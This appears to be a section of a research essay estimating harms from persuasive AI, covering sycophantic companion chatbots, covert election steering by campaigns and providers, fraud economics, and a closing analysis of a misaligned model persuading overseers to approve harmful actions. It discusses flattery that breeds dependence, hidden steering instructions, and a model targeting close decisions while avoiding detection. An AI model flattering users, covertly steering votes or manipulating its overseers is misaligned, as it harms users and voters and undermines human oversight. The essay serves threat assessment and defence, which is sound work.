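In conversation, deception and pressure seem to add less than one might fear to the persuasiveness of a model that already argues for one side. For a threat estimate, it is reasonable to assume that the share of people who change sides is 14 to 18 points higher on policy, and 27 to 30 points higher on investment, after such a conversation than after reading a one-sided text. For what people do with small sums of their own money, the estimate is 0 to 10 points.

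### Companions and flattery

A chatbot can harm someone without any hidden aim if it learns to please its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this by having people discuss a personal conflict with an AI that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt more in the right, by 1.06 points on the study's rating scale (interval 0.8 to 1.3). They were also 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship and 0.51 points more likely to want to use the AI again. They rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a company that trains its models on user ratings could make this problem worse without intending to. The experiment measured what people said they intended to do after the conversation, and some may have repaired the relationship anyway.

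Longer use does not necessarily lead to greater average harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, or playing word games. They did so on more than six days a week. The study found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks, which could mean the chatbot made them more sociable or left them wanting more than it provided.

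The participants used the chatbot because a study assigned it to them. Someone who seeks out a companion at a bad time in their life and talks to it for hours each night may respond quite differently. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) argues that heavy use alone cannot explain how people fare. It cites research on the companion app Replika in which emotionally dependent users often felt responsible for what they believed were the chatbot's needs and feelings.

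Interviews and users' own accounts describe how this can go wrong. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises one such study by Laestadius and colleagues. People who had become dependent on Replika found it intimate and always available, and reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. Other research found a group of "satisfied dependents" who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use, so a study that measured only average loneliness would count them as successes.

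Case reports of severe harm can establish that it is possible and suggest how it happens, but they are very weak evidence of how often it happens. Suppose a service has 50 million users, and journalists, doctors and courts document 500 severe breakdowns among them in a year. If the chatbot caused all of these and there were no others, the yearly rate is 1 in 100,000. If only one case in 50 comes to light, it is 1 in 2,000. But if one person in 1,000 has such a breakdown every year anyway, 50,000 users would have had one without the chatbot. Many of them would have talked to it about their troubles, so the 500 reports would be consistent with the chatbot causing no harm.

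### What an average of 0.03 SD can hide

Consider an experiment in which contact with an AI shifts people by 0.03 SD on average, close to the 0.034 SD of the covert campaign on basic income. Everyone may have moved by 0.03 SD, which hardly matters to any of them. Or 99% of people may not have moved at all, while 1% moved by 3 SD:

(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 3) = 0.03.

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the first possibility is a shift of less than one point for each person. The second is a shift of 75 points for one person in a hundred. The average can't distinguish them, but other features of the same data can:

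| | No contact | Everyone moves 0.03 SD | 1% move 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| People per 10,000 who score above 3 SD | 13 | 15 | 63 |

*Assumes that scores follow a bell curve without contact, and that the 1% are a random group.*

An experiment needs about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the average shift, but only about 4,000 to detect the increase in spread. Any study large enough to detect the average shift could therefore also check for a strongly affected minority. A wider spread could also arise if some people moved up and others down, so researchers would also need to report how many people in each group changed by a large amount, such as 2 SD or more.

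Measuring each person before and after makes rare, large effects easier to detect. If people's answers normally vary by about 0.5 SD between surveys, a change of 3 SD stands out, and a treated group of 1,000 should contain about ten such people. The control group is still necessary because some people change their minds dramatically for other reasons. Repeating the test would show whether the same people are strongly affected each time.

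Opinion scales are poor at identifying these people, since only someone who starts near one end can move 75 points. Measures of money spent, hours of use, contact with friends and visits to a doctor leave more room for extreme changes and are closer to the harms that matter.

The sample also has to include the people at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship or vulnerable groups. Both had ethical reasons for caution, but their experiments leave out many of the people who might be most affected. The experiments also don't show who those people are. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 personal and other factors in each set of decisions and found two significant links, one of them between low self-esteem and worse purchases, but chance alone would produce about three.

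Ordinary experiments are too small to detect rarer harms. If a study follows 3,000 people and none of them comes to serious harm, it can rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 people. Only the companies that run chatbots have samples of that size. When they change a model, they could give the new version to a random half of their users first and compare how many people in each half stop sleeping, make unusually large payments or talk about harming themselves. Linking those records to medical data, with users' consent, would also include people who stopped logging in.

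## From an effect size to a threat estimate

An estimate of a political threat can start by multiplying the number of voters a persuader reaches by the lasting change in how they vote. In an election with one million voters, a campaign might get 2% of them, or 20,000 people, to talk to its chatbot. If the conversations raise its candidate's share of those people's votes by a lasting 1 percentage point, the candidate gains 200 votes. In another election of the same size, half the voters might use one company's chatbot, which covertly steers them towards a candidate. If the average lasting effect on those 500,000 people is also 1 percentage point, the candidate gains 5,000 votes.

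All of these inputs are illustrative. The campaign's 1 pp is roughly the shift towards a US presidential candidate that remained after six weeks. Using it here assumes that a point on the scale used to measure that shift is worth a percentage point of votes, which nobody has shown. The provider's 1 pp is the covert effect on opinions of basic income, which could be zero. In both elections, the margin changes by more than the number of votes gained if some of the new supporters would otherwise have backed the opponent. If all 200 would have, the margin changes by 400.

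### Who talks to chatbots about elections

The provider in the example would need almost the whole market, because only about half of US adults use chatbots at all. Far fewer use them for politics. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterms, 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

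Of that 8%, about three quarters looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Use was higher among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%), who are more likely to vote, so the share of voters who use chatbots this way may be below 8%.

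Chatbot companies can count conversations directly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week before mid-October. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics or social issues and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, which is at most about 25 conversations in the sample.

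A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Suppose someone has eight conversations a week for the four weeks before an election, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election. The chance that at least one of them is about the election is then 15%. Pew's survey also found that 15% of chatbot users were looking for election information. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation gives everyone the same chance, while in reality some people discuss politics constantly and others never do.

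Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the share in October. A persuasive effect that fades within weeks has no time to fade if the conversation takes place shortly before the person votes.

Most people still wanted information rather than a decision. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found the same in a separate analysis of Anthropic's data. But Anthropic found that requests for help deciding were much more common for ballot measures and judicial elections. Voters who spoke to NPR for *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Campaign persuasion works best in these kinds of contests.

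A campaign has to start the conversation itself. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns that used chatbots to text voters in 2026, to learn what they cared about and sometimes to change their minds. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

The best figures on how many voters reply come from Vector Political, a firm that sells the service. One of its partners told NPR, for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. By July, the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. At that rate, the campaign in the example would have to send roughly two texts to every voter to reach the assumed 2%, which is optimistic but possible. It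 would then have about as many conversations as the firm had across all its clients in half a year. The firm did not say how many of those who replied were already supporters, or whether any of them voted differently.

### What a changed vote costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the price of a vote won by chatbot. In a survey experiment on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, an older Claude model and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later. The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside the experiment:

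| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, offering people $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

*The last column divides the cost of a conversation by an effect of 5 pp. Hedrih gives the top of the range in the published paper as $75.*

To estimate the cost of traditional methods, Chen and colleagues used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, which cost 5 cents per view. They assumed that an ad's effect in real life is 1% of its effect in a survey, or 0.05 percentage points, which gives $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100 per vote.

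The chatbot looks cheaper than the ads only because Chen and colleagues discounted the two effects differently. They counted 100% of the chatbot's survey effect but only 1% of the ads', which was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they had asked how much of an ad's effect would survive in the real world. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, a vote won by ads would cost about $7. With the same 14%, a vote won by chatbot would cost about $340 to $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have understated the ads' effect and overstated the chatbot's, so their figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

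The 5 pp is also an effect on a policy opinion, rather than on support for a candidate. If the effect on candidate support is 1 pp, as assumed, each vote would cost $240 to $370, and the campaign in the example would pay $48,000 to $74,000 for its 200 votes. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that untested ads cost $200 per vote, so the same money spent on those ads would buy 240 to 370 votes.

Traditional methods scale better mainly because so few people accept an invitation to talk politics with a chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so the campaign would gain at most 5,500 votes there, even if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered payment, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the ad reached half of all American adults and they responded at the same rate, it would win about 57,000 votes. The response rate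 may have been higher because the ad came from a university.

A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. That is fewer than the 57,000 in the Meta estimate, which assumes an audience three times as large. Per person reached, the two methods are nearly equal, at 5 votes per 10,000 for YouTube and 4.4 for the chatbot. The scale advantage of traditional ads therefore also depends on the discount. At the median expert's discount of 14%, YouTube would win 294,000 votes.

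### From votes to results

The two central estimates change a great deal when the inputs vary over plausible ranges:

| Persuader and situation | Voters reached | Effect (pp) | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaign** | | | |
| Central assumption | 2% | 1 | 200 |
| Nothing lasts until election day | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Few people reply | 0.5% | 1 | 50 |
| Many people reply | 5% | 1 | 500 |
| Little-known ballot measure | 2% | 5 | 1,000 |
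| **Provider that raises the subject covertly** | | | |
| Central assumption | 50% | 1 | 5,000 |
| No covert effect | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller provider | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Top of the interval for the covert effect | 50% | 3.7 | 18,500 |
| **Provider that slants answers to election questions** | | | |
| Well-known candidates | 8% | 1 | 800 |
| Little-known ballot measure, a month before | 8% | 5 | 4,000 |
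| Little-known ballot measure, on election day | 8% | 13 | 10,400 |

*Per million voters. The effects of 5 and 13 pp are those that Chen and colleagues found a month after a conversation and immediately after it.*

The interval for the covert effect extends down to −1.6 pp, at which the provider's candidate would lose 8,000 votes. The possibility of no effect deserves particular weight in a presidential race, because Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly for how easily opinions on it would move. The last row is also an upper estimate, because it assumes that everyone who looks for election information asks about that measure on the day.

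Real margins show which of these gains could matter:

| Contest | Winning margin per million votes |
|---|---|
| US president, Florida, 2000 | 90 |
| US president, Michigan, 2016 | 2,200 |
| US president, Georgia, 2020 | 2,400 |
| US president, Wisconsin, 2020 | 6,300 |
| US president, Pennsylvania, 2024 | 17,000 |
| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 38,000 |

The campaign's 200 votes would have changed only the result in Florida. The provider's 5,000 would have reversed the results in Michigan and Georgia, and in Wisconsin too if at least a quarter of those voters had switched from the opponent. Without such switching, reversing Pennsylvania's result would have required an effect near the top of the interval. In the British referendum, the 18,500 votes at the top of the interval would have been slightly less than half the margin, so they would not have changed the result even if all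 of them had come from the other side.

These contests are famous because they were close or important, and a persuader can't be sure beforehand which races will be close. Suppose the margin in a competitive race of a million voters is equally likely to be anything from a 100,000-vote win to a 100,000-vote loss. A provider that shifts the margin by 10,000 votes, the most that 5,000 switchers can achieve, changes the result in 5% of such races (10,000 ÷ 200,000). A campaign that shifts it by 400 votes changes the result in one race in 500.

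A provider could steer every race at once. In 40 competitive legislative races, it would change two results on average, which could decide who controls a closely divided chamber. That estimate depends on the covert effect. If there is a 50% chance that the effect is zero, the average falls to one.

### What works against a persuader

Rival campaigns are the most obvious obstacle. If a rival runs an equally persuasive chatbot and reaches as many voters, the two gains cancel. If it reaches half as many, the first campaign's net gain falls from 200 votes to 100. Competing messages also weaken the effect of each conversation afterwards, which may be one reason so little of the effect on presidential preferences lasted.

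Many people dislike the idea of AI political outreach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about. It randomly varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. People found a chatbot contact less acceptable than a human one and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Openly aiming to persuade rather than inform had similar effects.

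Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that this dislike may limit how many people AI campaigns can reach. But they found a consistent penalty for using AI on every outcome except willingness to take part, so people may still answer a chatbot they disapprove of. The experiment measured reactions to an imagined encounter, so response rates from actual texting campaigns would be better evidence.

Warnings seem to offer limited protection. People who knew that a chatbot would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds almost as much as people who didn't know, and more than half of the shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is talking to a machine, which at least lets the voter refuse to continue.

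Perceived bias probably reduces persuasion more. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, each step down a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with about 2 points less belief change. If an accusation of bias lowered someone's trust by two steps, the effect might shrink from 11–15 points to 7–11, or by about a third. The experiments did not assign trust at random, so this is a rough estimate.

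A chatbot's tendency to agree with its users can also work against a persuader. The behavioural scientist Rafael Batista told NPR that a chatbot may select information that strengthens the view a voter already leans towards. This would make voters on both sides more confident and leave vote totals almost unchanged.

A dominant provider avoids several of these obstacles. No rival can reply inside the conversation, and because the user started it, the provider doesn't have to overcome a dislike of unsolicited contact. Users also get no warning about steering that hasn't been discovered. Disclosure rules for campaign texts don't help, because users already know they are talking to an AI but don't know its aim.

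Users may still suspect the provider of bias. In the basic income experiment, users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and a leak or an audit could confirm such suspicions and cause a scandal. The provider's users also still talk to friends and follow the news, unless they have come to rely on the chatbot for conversation and news too. Even if these obstacles halved the provider's effect, it would still gain 2,500 votes per million, more than the margin in Michigan or Georgia.

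### Is ease of deployment the real danger?

The philosopher Robin McKenna argues in the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?* that persuasive AI would be worrying even if it were no better than people at changing minds, because anyone with the resources to build it could easily deploy it on a vast scale. A few powerful actors could therefore come to dominate the arguments that the public hears. McKenna's view that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans predates the contests in which AI beat expert debaters, but the argument does not depend on that view.

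The figures for campaigns do not support it. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid per conversation, so a free model would lower the price by about 1%. To win the provider's 5,000 votes, a campaign would need 500,000 conversations. It could afford the $1.2 million to $1.8 million for these, but fewer than one in 100 people who saw the Meta ad had a proper conversation, so the campaign would need an audience more than 50 times the size of the electorate. With only its original 20,000 conversations, it would need a lasting effect of 25 percentage points, far larger than any researchers have measured for a candidate.

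McKenna's argument fits a provider much better. With the same effect per person, the provider gains 25 times as many votes as the campaign because it already has the audience. It can begin steering by changing a hidden instruction, though writing one that works takes some care. When Velez and colleagues tested their first draft, the chatbot brought up basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when told to argue for the policy, but in only 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. Any company that builds chatbots could fix such a problem in days.

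So the danger comes more from control of an audience than from cheap content. Persuasive power still matters, because the number of votes changed is the size of the audience multiplied by the average effect per person. These estimates do not test McKenna's broader concern that public debate could become narrower, without changing any election result, if millions of people got their arguments from the same two or three chatbots.

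### When the target is one person

To estimate the threat from an AI that manipulates individuals, we need the probability that contact with it causes a person serious harm that would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying this probability by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of victims. An average shift in opinion cannot replace this probability, because the same average can occur with many victims or none.

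A threat estimate also needs separate probabilities for different kinds of people. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1% are highly vulnerable. If using it adds a 1 in 100 risk of serious harm for them and a 1 in a million risk for everyone else, it seriously harms about 1,000 vulnerable people and 10 others. If a study excluded the vulnerable group for ethical reasons, even a perfect measurement of the risk to everyone else would lead us to expect about 10 victims instead of 1,010.

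A fraudster cares about the chance that a conversation ends in a payment. If it costs $3 to get someone into a conversation and the average victim loses $2,000, the fraud is profitable when more than about one conversation in 670 succeeds. If a human fraudster's time adds $30 per conversation, the break-even rate is about one in 60. The argument that AI is easy to deploy is therefore much stronger for fraud than for campaigns. Cheap conversations make it profitable to approach people who would rarely fall for the trick, and to steal sums too small to be worth a person's time. These dollar figures are assumptions that anyone with data on real fraud could replace.

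### When the target is an overseer

A misaligned model that wants its overseers to approve something needs to change one decision. The average 13-point shift from a conversation with a recent model is a poor guide to its chances, because they depend on the overseer's initial view. Suppose an engineer will deploy a model only if their confidence in its safety reaches 90 out of 100. A 13-point increase changes the decision if they start at 80, but not if they start at 40 or would have approved anyway. A model that can tell which decisions are close would focus on those, and so have more influence than the average shift suggests.

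The necessary input is the probability *p* that one attempt makes an overseer approve something harmful that they would otherwise have rejected. If the model makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give the model a chance of about 10%, and 100 attempts give it 63%.

Detection reduces this risk. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of exposing the model, which then loses access. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Raising the chance of exposure to 19% lowers this to 5%. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people relied less on Claude once they noticed its bad advice. They learned the right answers from the quiz, though, while an overseer may never learn that an approval was a mistake.

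A second reviewer helps if the two fail independently. Both would then approve the same harmful proposal only once in 10,000 attempts, and the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be about 1%. If both read the same misleading report by the model, they may make the same mistake, and the second reviewer adds little protection.

None of the persuasion experiments described so far measured *p* for experts reviewing an AI's work. The closest result is that quiz takers chose a wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it. Some would have chosen it anyway, and the quiz takers had neither an expert's knowledge nor much time to check.

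A laboratory could estimate *p* by giving its reviewers realistic decisions with known right answers and randomly assigning a model to advise honestly or to push for the harmful option. If reviewers approved nothing harmful in 300 decisions where the model pushed for it, the laboratory could be 95% confident that *p* was below about 1%. A model with 100 attempts could still be likely to succeed at least once. Showing that *p* was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a failure, which is more than any team of experts could review. The laboratory would therefore have to rely on giving the model fewer chances to influence important decisions, and on checks that do not involve the model.
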